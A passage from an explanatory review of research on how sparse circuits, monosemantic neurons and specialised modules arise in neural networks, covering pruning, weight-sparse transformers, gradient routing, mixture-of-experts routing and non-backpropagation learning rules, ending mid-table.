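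Of 40 networks trained on the simple and composite skills together, 27 learned the composite skill within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the composite skill alone did. This is probably because a network can first learn the four small parities and then combine their results, which is much easier than finding the 16-position rule directly. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite skill faster and somewhat more often than those with one.

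This is strong causal evidence that, on this task, the other skills in the data affect whether a circuit forms. It also limits the lottery ticket idea, because a network that can represent a skill, and can learn it alongside certain other skills, may still fail to learn it alone. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that many real skills do not need such broad training.

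They then tested whether pruning could separate two composite skills in one network. They deleted the neurons whose removal least affected the skill they wanted to keep, then briefly trained the pruned network on that skill. The skill they had tried to remove often partly recovered with a little training, so some of its mechanism had survived. The two skills were much more entangled with some random seeds than with others. Further training with a penalty that removes whole neurons separated them much more cleanly, so the overlap was not necessary for the task.

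The goal of the last test was to prune Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, while keeping its ability to predict Python code. Deleting neurons quickly raised the loss, but further training on Python restored much of the performance. After a moderate amount of this training, models that had lost random neurons performed as well as models that had lost the neurons with the lowest estimated importance for Python. The model's knowledge of Python may be spread over many neurons, or the further training may have repaired the damage so well that the original choice of neurons no longer mattered. Pruning and retraining was still more efficient than training a new model, so the surviving neurons retained something useful.

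### Pruning to find circuits

Researchers also use pruning to find circuits, by searching for the smallest set of components that preserves a behaviour. During this search, they normally leave the surviving weights unchanged to test whether the selected components are sufficient for the behaviour. Further training would weaken the test because it could create a new mechanism.

Testing every component separately takes a lot of computation, so many searches estimate its importance from the gradient. Michaud and colleagues estimate the effect of deleting a group of weights as

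$$\left|\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i\right| ,$$

where the sum runs over the weights $\theta_i$ in the group. This is accurate only if the loss changes nearly linearly as the weights shrink to zero. Suppose two components each contribute 0.5 to an output that should be 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The error is zero, so the gradient is zero and the estimate gives both components an importance of zero. But deleting either one raises the loss to 0.125. In Llama 3.2 1B, the estimates correlated only moderately with the measured effects of deletion.

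Even an accurate search may find only one of several circuits that can each perform the task, and that circuit may not be the part of the network that learned the task first.

The experiments on untrained weights show that a search with enough freedom over which weights to keep can produce an ability that the original network did not have. A researcher can check for this by running the same search on a randomised copy of the model, allowing the same number of components. If the search finds an equally good circuit there, the circuit found in the trained model is weak evidence of what training built.

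## Experiments that impose sparsity or specialisation during training

Changing the training procedure can show what made a structure form, which pruning a finished network cannot do. If researchers train two networks that differ in only one rule, and only one develops small circuits, the rule caused the difference. Observing that sparser networks have smaller circuits would be weaker evidence, because a third factor, such as the training data, could produce both.

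How much we can learn about ordinary training from such an experiment depends on what it changes. Removing weight decay from a network that normally groks shows whether grokking in that network depends on weight decay. Forcing 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero adds a constraint that ordinary training lacks. If small circuits then appear, the constraint is enough to produce them, but an unconstrained network may arrange the same computation differently.

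### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each AdamW update, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The zeroed weights still received gradients, so one could return if its next update made it larger in absolute value than a surviving weight. The network started dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell steadily, usually over the first half of training.

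In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a feature over many dimensions, which should discourage superposition. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in each layer. This helped beyond weight sparsity alone, but a stricter limit worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size.

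### Finding and testing a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. They described each circuit by its nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so backpropagation uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

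When a sparse and a dense model had about the same loss on Python code, the sparse model's circuits were on average roughly 16 times smaller across the tasks. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must end with a double quote. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

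1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is positive and nearly constant, whatever the text. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
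4. A positive copied value raises the score of the double quote, and a negative one raises the score of the single quote.

With made-up round numbers and a query of 5, the head would treat a short string like this:

| Token | Opening double quote | hello | world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector (key) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quote type (value) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

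The head copies a value of +0.987. If the string had opened with a single quote, the attention would be the same and the copied value would be −0.987.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. These components may therefore have other functions. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

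A second circuit, which determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, allowed a stronger test. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so this method should fail on long nested lists, closing them with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so they may use a similar method, though other mechanisms could produce the same error.

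### The cost of sparsity

With the model's size fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss on code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. Training on more data also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

As the weights became sparser, activity in the residual stream concentrated in fewer, larger values. The weight constraint can thus produce some activation sparsity beyond what the experimenters imposed directly.

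Gao and colleagues could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Training also leaves many dead neurons. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train special models is a downside, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

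Gao and colleagues studied an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The training loss penalises translation errors and differences between the dense model's predictions and those made by a mixture of sparse and dense layers.

In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results show that a feature found in the sparse model can control the dense model, but not that the dense model had formed the same circuit, because training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one.

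### Are the small circuits real?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

He then tested whether the search could find circuits for behaviour that the model had never learned. In a nonsense version of a pronoun task, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. Choosing which nodes to switch off had created an ability, as masks can in random networks.

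Drori also found circuits that behaved differently from the full model. One task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was not relying on this shortcut, since it answered correctly 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that nearly always failed on such prompts.

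Part of the problem came from normalisation layers, which divide activations by their overall size. Deleting most nodes reduces that size, so the next normalisation layer scales up the remaining activations. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori faults the search method, not training with sparse weights. The 16-fold difference is therefore good evidence that sparse training makes it easier to find small sets of nodes that can do a task, but weaker evidence that the full model uses only those nodes.

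### Evidence from single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted the weight as interpretable if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text and had to work reliably on new text.

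| Model | Interpretable share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training data. It is evidence that the sparsity constraint has a causal effect, and this evidence does not depend on the disputed search. Still, most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short explanation that passed the test.

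### Adding sparsity after training

Setting weights to zero may not be enough to make a model's circuits simpler. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights split more cleanly into clusters, but the circuits for recognising individual classes did not shrink. These circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the dense model and were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the main pruned models.

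Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well, and limited the magnifying effect of normalisation. Without that limit, the circuits of the most heavily pruned models looked smaller than they were. A dense model trained further without pruning also had slightly larger circuits than the original, so pruning caused only part of the increase in circuit size.

This result may differ from OpenAI's because of when sparsity was imposed. A network trained with few connections has to organise its computation around them, whereas one pruned after training has already spread its computation out. But Zhang also studied images instead of code, removed a smaller share of the weights and counted nodes instead of edges, which could also explain the difference. Comparing a dense code model pruned after training with one trained to be sparse would test the effect of timing more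 directly.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a dense model's weights in sparse form while leaving its computation almost unchanged. Their method, described in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximates a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. In models including GPT-2 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the method gave circuits with fewer connections than the alternatives at equal accuracy. Exact factors that were not sparse did not have this advantage.

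This suggests that ordinary training, which does not impose sparsity, produces some computation that has a compact description. However, the researchers chose the new units, which are not the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues' earlier finding that small sets of ordinary MLP neurons control some behaviours does not have this limitation.

### Controlling which weights an example can change

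Researchers can also impose specialisation by changing credit assignment. In gradient routing, the experimenter decides which parts of a network may learn from each training example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by multiplying gradients by a mask on their way back through the network. For the single neuron in the first section, the change to an incoming weight becomes

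$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\, m\, e\, v\, \phi'(h)\, x_j ,$$

where the mask $m$ depends on the training example. If $m = 1$, the neuron learns as usual. If $m = 0$, its incoming weights ignore the example. The neuron still contributes to the output in both cases, because the mask affects only the backward pass.

In the earlier two-neuron example, a mask of 0 on neuron A would cancel the changes of +0.2 and +0.1 to its incoming weights. Its outgoing weight would still rise by 0.4, because that update does not pass back through the neuron. A mask on activations therefore blocks only some of the learning from an example.

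In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Masks let digits 0–4 train only the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 only the last 16, and an L1 penalty discouraged unnecessary activity. A separate decoder, trained afterwards and given only the last 16 numbers, reconstructed digits 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied across 20 runs.

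Limiting what each half learned would not have produced this separation on its own. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of the digits also encodes the other five well, because all digits are made of similar strokes. The experiment is strong evidence that masks and a penalty together can produce a division of labour, but it does not show how much each contributed.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every dimension of the residual stream except one. After training, the output direction for "California" matched that dimension better than any other token's did. The directions for "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were close behind, although gradients had not been blocked for those tokens. Increasing the activation in that dimension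 made the model write about California.

They call this spread to related examples "absorption". One plausible reason for it is that a component that already helps with one example also reduces the error on similar ones, which leaves other components less to learn. In the California experiment, however, some of the spread may occur because related place names have similar output directions in any language model.

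Absorption could make it possible to isolate a skill when only some of the relevant examples are labelled. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, directed learning about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When only part of the data was labelled, this removed the ability more effectively than leaving the labelled stories out of training. But the model's general performance fell considerably, as one of the developers acknowledged in an online discussion of the paper.

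Later methods block updates to the weights themselves. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than the original method, which masks only the activation gradients. The original method also slowed learning. Its losses at the end of training were about the same as those of a model 20% of the way through training on loosely filtered data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, direct chosen kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules that a developer can switch on or off.

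All these methods show that where gradients flow can determine where a network stores a skill. Ordinary backpropagation has no such masks, except that inactive neurons have zero slope and therefore block gradients. This blocking depends on the network's own activity rather than a label.

### Branches that divide the work

An architecture can encourage specialisation without assigning roles to its parts. AlexNet, an image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012, had two parallel branches because it did not fit on one graphics processor. In the first layer, one branch learned mostly edge detectors that ignored colour, and the other learned mostly colour detectors. This happened in every run, although the branches could swap roles. The architecture separated the detectors into two groups, edges and colours were both useful for classifying the images, and the starting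 weights probably determined which branch learned which type.

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in InceptionV1, another image classifier. One early layer had 256 neurons, and all nine that distinguished coloured from black-and-white areas were in a branch of only 32. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be about (1/8)⁹, or one in 134 million. But InceptionV1's branches use filters of different sizes, so some may suit certain features better from the start.

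Voss and colleagues suggest that features end up in the same branch because later neurons can use only the outputs of earlier neurons in that branch, so the earlier neurons receive gradients that favour features useful to the later ones. The researchers also found related groupings in the weights of networks without branches. Branches may therefore reveal, and perhaps strengthen, a division that the data already encourage.

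### Experts and the router

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router decides which of the small MLPs, called experts, process each token. It gives every expert a probability $p_i$, and the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and only the $k$ most probable experts take part. The others do not process the token, so their weights get no gradient from it.

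This can make a small advantage grow. Suppose two experts start with an error of 1, each token sent to an expert reduces its error by 10%, and the router scores the first expert slightly higher. If the router sends the next 20 tokens to the first expert, that expert's error falls to 0.12 while the second's stays at 1. Training the router to reduce the loss then raises the first expert's score further. At the extreme, a few experts process all the tokens and the rest stay untrained.

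Developers prevent this with load balancing. A common method, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer used in *Switch Transformers* (2022), adds a penalty proportional to

$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is its average probability. With four equally used experts, the sum gives 1. If the first expert has an average probability of 0.7 and receives every token, it gives 2.8. The gradient lowers the probabilities of overused experts, so more tokens go to the others.

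A router can use its experts equally without their specialising, since choosing experts at random would have the same effect. Balancing can also prevent specialisation. Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that developers often calculate the balancing penalty over only a few texts at a time. If all of those texts are computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code over every expert. When Qiu and colleagues calculated the penalty over a much larger, more varied batch, experts specialised more by subject and the models performed better. Because they changed how balancing worked, this is good causal evidence that the penalty affects what experts learn.

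Experts specialise by subject more in some models than in others. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that some experts in their model handled a disproportionate share of scientific papers or code, while others specialised in particular groups of tokens. They found much less specialisation by subject in Mixtral, an earlier model.

Sending tokens to different experts separates some kinds of work, but neurons within a specialised expert can still mix features. In toy models, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found less mixing when a smaller share of the experts was active. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues (2026) reporting that the active units in language models remain polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues obtained much more interpretable neurons by letting only eight fire in each MLP.

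Researchers can also assign the roles themselves by combining experts with gradient masks. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), text about hazardous subjects updates only a few designated experts, and general text updates only the original ones. The router learns from both kinds of text but cannot send general text to the designated experts. The original experts therefore process general text alone, and the hazardous knowledge they already contain is supposed to fade because their training does not reinforce it. A developer can then remove the designated experts.

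## Sparse and specialised structure under learning rules other than backpropagation

Gradient masks and routers change which weights backpropagation can update, but training still uses a backward pass. Some other learning rules have no backward pass, so if a structure also appears under one of them, backpropagation isn't necessary for it. The comparison is harder to interpret when the rule also changes the objective, and several of these rules reward sparse activity directly.

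### Hebbian learning and competition

In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a weight grows when its input and the unit it leads to are active together. In the simplest version described by Wadhwa and Madhow (2016), in *Learning Sparse, Distributed Representations using the Hebbian Principle*, a unit with weights $w$ and activation $y$ responds to an input $x$ with the update

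$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, y\, x ,$$

and the rule then rescales $w$ to length 1 so that it cannot grow without limit. Unlike the one-neuron formula for backpropagation, the update contains neither the output error nor the outgoing weight.

Suppose two units receive the same two inputs and the learning rate is 0.5. On the input (1, 0), unit A has an activation of 0.8 and unit B an activation of 0.6. The rule adds 0.4 to A's first weight and 0.3 to B's. Under the strictest kind of competition, only the most active unit learns, so B's weights stay the same.

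| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| After (1, 0), no competition | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.75, 0.66) |
| After (0, 1) as well, no competition | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| After (1, 0), with competition | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| After (0, 1) as well, with competition | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) |

Without competition, the second update undoes the first. If (1, 0) appeared more often, both units would drift towards it and end up the same. With competition, A learns to respond to the first input and B to the second, even if one input is more common. The starting weights determine which unit responds to which input, as they often do under gradient descent.

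Wadhwa and Madhow cite proofs that the weights of linear units without competition all converge to the data's largest principal component, the direction in which the data varies most. They also cite proofs that if only the most active unit learns, the units' weights converge to the centres of clusters in the data.

Inhibition between units is a milder form of competition. Suppose the inputs alone would give two units activations of 1 and 0.6, and each unit subtracts half its activation from the other. They settle at about 0.93 and 0.13. If each subtracts 60% of its activation instead, the weaker unit drops to 0 and the stronger one stays at 1.

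Networks can learn this inhibition too. Obeid, Ramambason and Pehlevan (2019), in *Structured and Deep Similarity Matching via Structured and Deep Hebbian Networks*, use the updates

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta\,(r_i x_j - W_{ij}), \qquad \Delta L_{ij} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,(r_i r_j - L_{ij}),$$

where $r_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ after the network has settled, $W_{ij}$ is its weight from input $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the strength of inhibition between units $i$ and $j$. Units that are often active together inhibit each other more, which pushes them towards different features.

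Each update uses only the activity at the two ends of a connection, but together the updates optimise an objective for the whole network, which is to give similar outputs to similar inputs, as measured by their dot products. This objective splits into a sum of terms, one for each connection, so no error has to travel backwards. In the multilayer version, feedback connections can carry the activity of later layers to earlier ones.

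Whether this objective rewards sparsity depends on the activation function. If a unit fires only when its input exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, the objective contains an L1 penalty proportional to $\lambda$ times the unit's activation, so the experimenter sets the strength of the sparsity penalty by choosing the threshold.

Wadhwa and Madhow imposed sparsity more directly. Their method adjusts each unit's bias so that the unit is active on about 20% of inputs. It also adds units for inputs the existing ones represent poorly, and removes units whose activity correlates too strongly with that of others. In image networks trained one layer at a time, the learned features gave more accurate classification than autoencoder features on CIFAR photographs, and about the same accuracy on two simpler datasets. This shows that a local rule can learn useful sparse features, but it can't explain why sparsity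 appears in networks without an activity target.

### Sparse coding of natural images

*Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996) is the best-known example of an imposed penalty producing recognisable features. Olshausen and Field rebuilt small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and penalised the use of many patterns at once. Most of the learned patterns were small, oriented edges, similar to those that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex.

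The loss has the same form as that of a sparse autoencoder. But sparse coding has no encoder that calculates the strengths in one pass, so it searches for the best strengths for each patch. Safa (2024), in *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks*, gives a version in which two updates alternate. Let $o$ be the input, $c$ the list of strengths, $\Phi$ the matrix of patterns and $e = \Phi c - o$ the reconstruction error. The updates are

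$$c \leftarrow \mathrm{shrink}\!\left(c - \eta_c \Phi^\top e\right), \qquad \Phi_{ij} \leftarrow \Phi_{ij} - \eta_d\, e_i\, c_j .$$

The shrink function moves every strength towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.1, strengths of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.05 become 0.4, −0.2 and 0. The signal for a weight is the error at one pixel times the strength of one pattern, so patterns with zero strength do not change. The patterns compete because they all share the same error. Once one pattern accounts for an edge in the patch, little error remains there for the others.

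The penalty explains why the strengths are sparse, but it contains no term for edges, so the patterns' edge-like form must come largely from the photographs. Principal component analysis, which has no sparsity penalty, describes similar patches with patterns that extend over the whole patch, so this result needs both the penalty and the data. Backpropagation also produces edge detectors in the first layers of image classifiers such as AlexNet, which suggests that edge detectors depend more on natural images than on how the network assigns credit.

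Safa tested whether sparse coding protects what a network has already learned. Two one-layer networks learned ten handwritten digits one class at a time, without seeing earlier classes again. The sparse coding network kept its accuracy on earlier digits much better than an ordinary supervised one. Safa's explanation is that silent units do not change, so a new digit alters only some of the weights. But the networks also differed in their objectives and use of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

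### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022 to train several layers without a backward pass. Each layer processes real (positive) data, such as an image with its correct label, and false (negative) data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Training raises the layer's goodness, usually the sum of its squared activations, on positive data and lowers it on negative data.

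For a neuron with activation $a$ and input $x_j$, raising the incoming weight $w_j$ changes the goodness at a rate of $2ax_j$. The weight update is therefore proportional to $ax_j$, with a positive sign for positive data and a negative sign for negative data. This is a Hebbian update whose direction depends on a signal shared by the whole layer. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each. Their output weights are fixed, so computing the update does not require knowing any downstream weights.

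Tosato et al. (2025), in *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, found that each category of input came to activate its own small group of neurons. Networks trained with standard backpropagation typically had less sparse activations. But the sparse pattern could also appear when the researchers used backpropagation to train networks on the forward-forward objective. This comparison separates the objective from the method of credit assignment, and the objective seems to explain much of the difference.

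Goodness contains no explicit reward for sparsity. Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, derived a condition under which one update makes a layer's response to a given input sparser. He measured sparsity by how unevenly activity is distributed over $n$ neurons:

$$S(h) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|h\|_1/\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

With four neurons, the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) score 0 and (2, 0, 0, 0) score 1.

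If a batch contains only one input, the update multiplies all its activations by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. Any change comes from overlap with other inputs. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 on a negative input. Lowering its goodness might reduce them to 2.4 and 0.8, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1. If a similar negative input activates both neurons equally, its update might subtract another 0.1 from each, leaving 2.3 and 0.7, a ratio of about 3.3 to 1. On positive data, the updates raise activations instead, so the same overlap makes them more even.

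The result of a full update therefore depends on the balance between positive and negative data. In Yang's tests on MNIST digits, usually more than half of the inputs met the condition for becoming sparser, but he did not explain why. His proof assumes a very wide layer and steps so small that no neuron switches between active and silent, so it describes how activity becomes more uneven among neurons that are already active, but not how neurons fall silent.

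### Neurons assigned to categories

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer variant that aims for monosemantic neurons. It divides the neurons into groups and assigns each group to one broad category of image. A positive pair is the sum of two inputs from that category, and a negative pair is the sum of one input from that category and one from another. The inputs were activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, rather than raw images.

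Example neurons in the first of three layers responded to specific objects such as eggnog. One second-layer neuron responded to chains, padlocks and necklaces, and one third-layer neuron responded to water in the background. Two language models judged whether a short description of each neuron fitted the 20 images that activated it most. For 430 selected neurons, they judged that the descriptions fitted about 83% of the time.

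Tang and colleagues stress that they used no sparsity penalty, but their design imposes both sparsity and specialisation. The groups share no weights, and during training each image goes only to the group for its category, so with ten categories, a tenth of the neurons process any one image. Only the finer division within a group could emerge from training. The researchers selected neurons whose top images were similar to each other, so 83% is not an estimate for a typical neuron. Training a network with the same groups and objective by backpropagation would show whether the learning rule contributed to this result.

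### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity in the layer below. The units first adjust their activity to reduce the prediction errors, and each weight then changes in proportion to the error at one end and the activity at the other. Safa uses the term "predictive coding" for a stack of sparse coding layers, each with its own sparsity penalty, so sparse activity is again part of the objective.

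Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that, under certain conditions, a predictive coding network makes nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation, using only local information. If such a network develops the same sparse features and specialised circuits as one trained with backpropagation, then these structures do not require a separate backward pass, but they may still depend on the learning signal that the two methods share.

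*From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (Smith, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained with a reversed forward-forward objective that behaves like predictive coding. The network's activity falls when an image and label match and rises when they don't. It has five layers of 700 neurons, and each layer receives input from the layers above and below and from its own previous state. Under certain conditions, each weight update is the product of the activity at the two ends of the connection and a global signal for whether the label matches.

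The network reached 95% accuracy on MNIST. After the label appeared, activity in the second layer stayed high for mismatched labels but returned to a low level for matching ones. In most layers, the signal from below cancelled the signals from above and from the layer itself. Earlier layers responded first, although the label entered at the top. These measurements are of total activity, which the objective controls directly. They are not evidence of activation sparsity, because a layer can have low total activity with every neuron slightly active.

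### Grokking without backpropagation

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) obtained grokking and wave-like features on modular arithmetic without a neural network. They used kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with every training example. A formula gives the exact solution for the training data, so there are no hidden weights to train step by step.

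An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity. Mallinar and colleagues changed the measure repeatedly with a method called a Recursive Feature Machine:

1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training data.
2. Measure how its outputs would change if each part of the input changed slightly.
3. Give the influential input directions more weight in the measure of similarity, and repeat.

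The second step uses the average gradient outer product,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i J_i^\top ,$$

where $J_i$ contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input at training example $i$. If the output is three times the first of two inputs and ignores the second, the gradient is always (3, 0). The only nonzero entry of $G$ is then a 9 for the first input, and the next kernel machine ignores the second input completely.

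The method therefore still uses gradients, but they describe how the output depends on the input, whereas backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on each weight. The method does not pass output error back through the layers to assign credit to hidden weights.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the machine had zero training loss at every iteration. Its test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight iterations, then rose sharply to 100%, although its feature matrix had been changing steadily before the rise. For addition and subtraction, the matrix developed blocks in which each entry depended only on the sum or the difference of its row and column indices, modulo 61. A matrix with the difference pattern is called circulant. For multiplication and division, the same pattern appeared once the researchers put the numbers in a suitable order.

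Multiplying a wave by one of these circulant blocks gives a wave of the same frequency. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with certain circulant blocks computes modular subtraction by the wave method that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. The argument for addition is almost identical. The proof assumes that the machine has all possible examples and uses a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each answer. It does not show that the repeated updates must find such matrices.

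Neural networks with one hidden layer, trained with AdamW, developed similar blocks in their first-layer weights. The researchers also transformed the inputs with a random matrix that had this block structure. When trained on 17.5% of the examples, networks given the transformed inputs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given the ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

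This is strong evidence that neither backpropagation nor a hidden layer is necessary for grokking or for wave-like features on this task, but it reveals little about sparsity among those features. A random circulant matrix generally contains every frequency, yet it was enough for good performance, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of 56 frequencies. A kernel machine also has no neurons, so it cannot reproduce the specialisation that He and colleagues found, with one frequency per neuron. Their account of frequencies competing during gradient descent is still the better explanation for that pattern.

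### Modules in evolved networks

Evolutionary algorithms use no gradients. They make many copies of a network with random changes, score each copy, and keep those that do best. Individual weights receive no signal of their own, so whether a weight survives depends on how well the whole network scores.

In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits of logic gates and small neural networks. In one task, a logic circuit with four inputs had to determine whether exactly one of the first two was on and exactly one of the last two was on. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution usually produced circuits that did not divide into separate parts. When the goal alternated every few generations between requiring both conditions and requiring at least one, the circuits developed a module for each pair of inputs. A circuit with separate modules can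 switch goals by changing only the part that combines their outputs. Randomly changing goals did not produce modules, so the goals apparently had to share subproblems.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved modular networks under a fixed goal by adding a cost for connections. The networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial eye. Those selected for both performance and low connection cost were much more modular than those selected only for performance, and they also performed better.

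On a task with two separate halves, a connection cost would favour modules because they need fewer connections. Connecting all eight inputs to all eight hidden units takes 64 connections, while connecting four inputs to four units in each half takes only 32 in total. The cost penalises connections directly, so weight sparsity is built into this experiment, but the grouping into modules also depends on the task. Changing goals had a similar effect without a connection cost.

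### Comparing learning rules on equal terms

These cases show that several kinds of structure can form without backpropagation, but backpropagation may still influence the structure of networks trained with it. Two learning rules can produce similar structures in different ways. In the attention model of Catteau and colleagues, for example, any method that finds the loss minimum should produce separate heads if there is enough data, but the learning rule could still affect how soon the heads separate or whether training gets stuck before they do. The gradient-routing experiments are direct evidence that credit assignment can also affect where a network stores a skill.

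Differences in ability make comparisons less reliable. Tang and colleagues report these test accuracies for networks trained from scratch:

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 87.9% | 91.7% | 65.9% |
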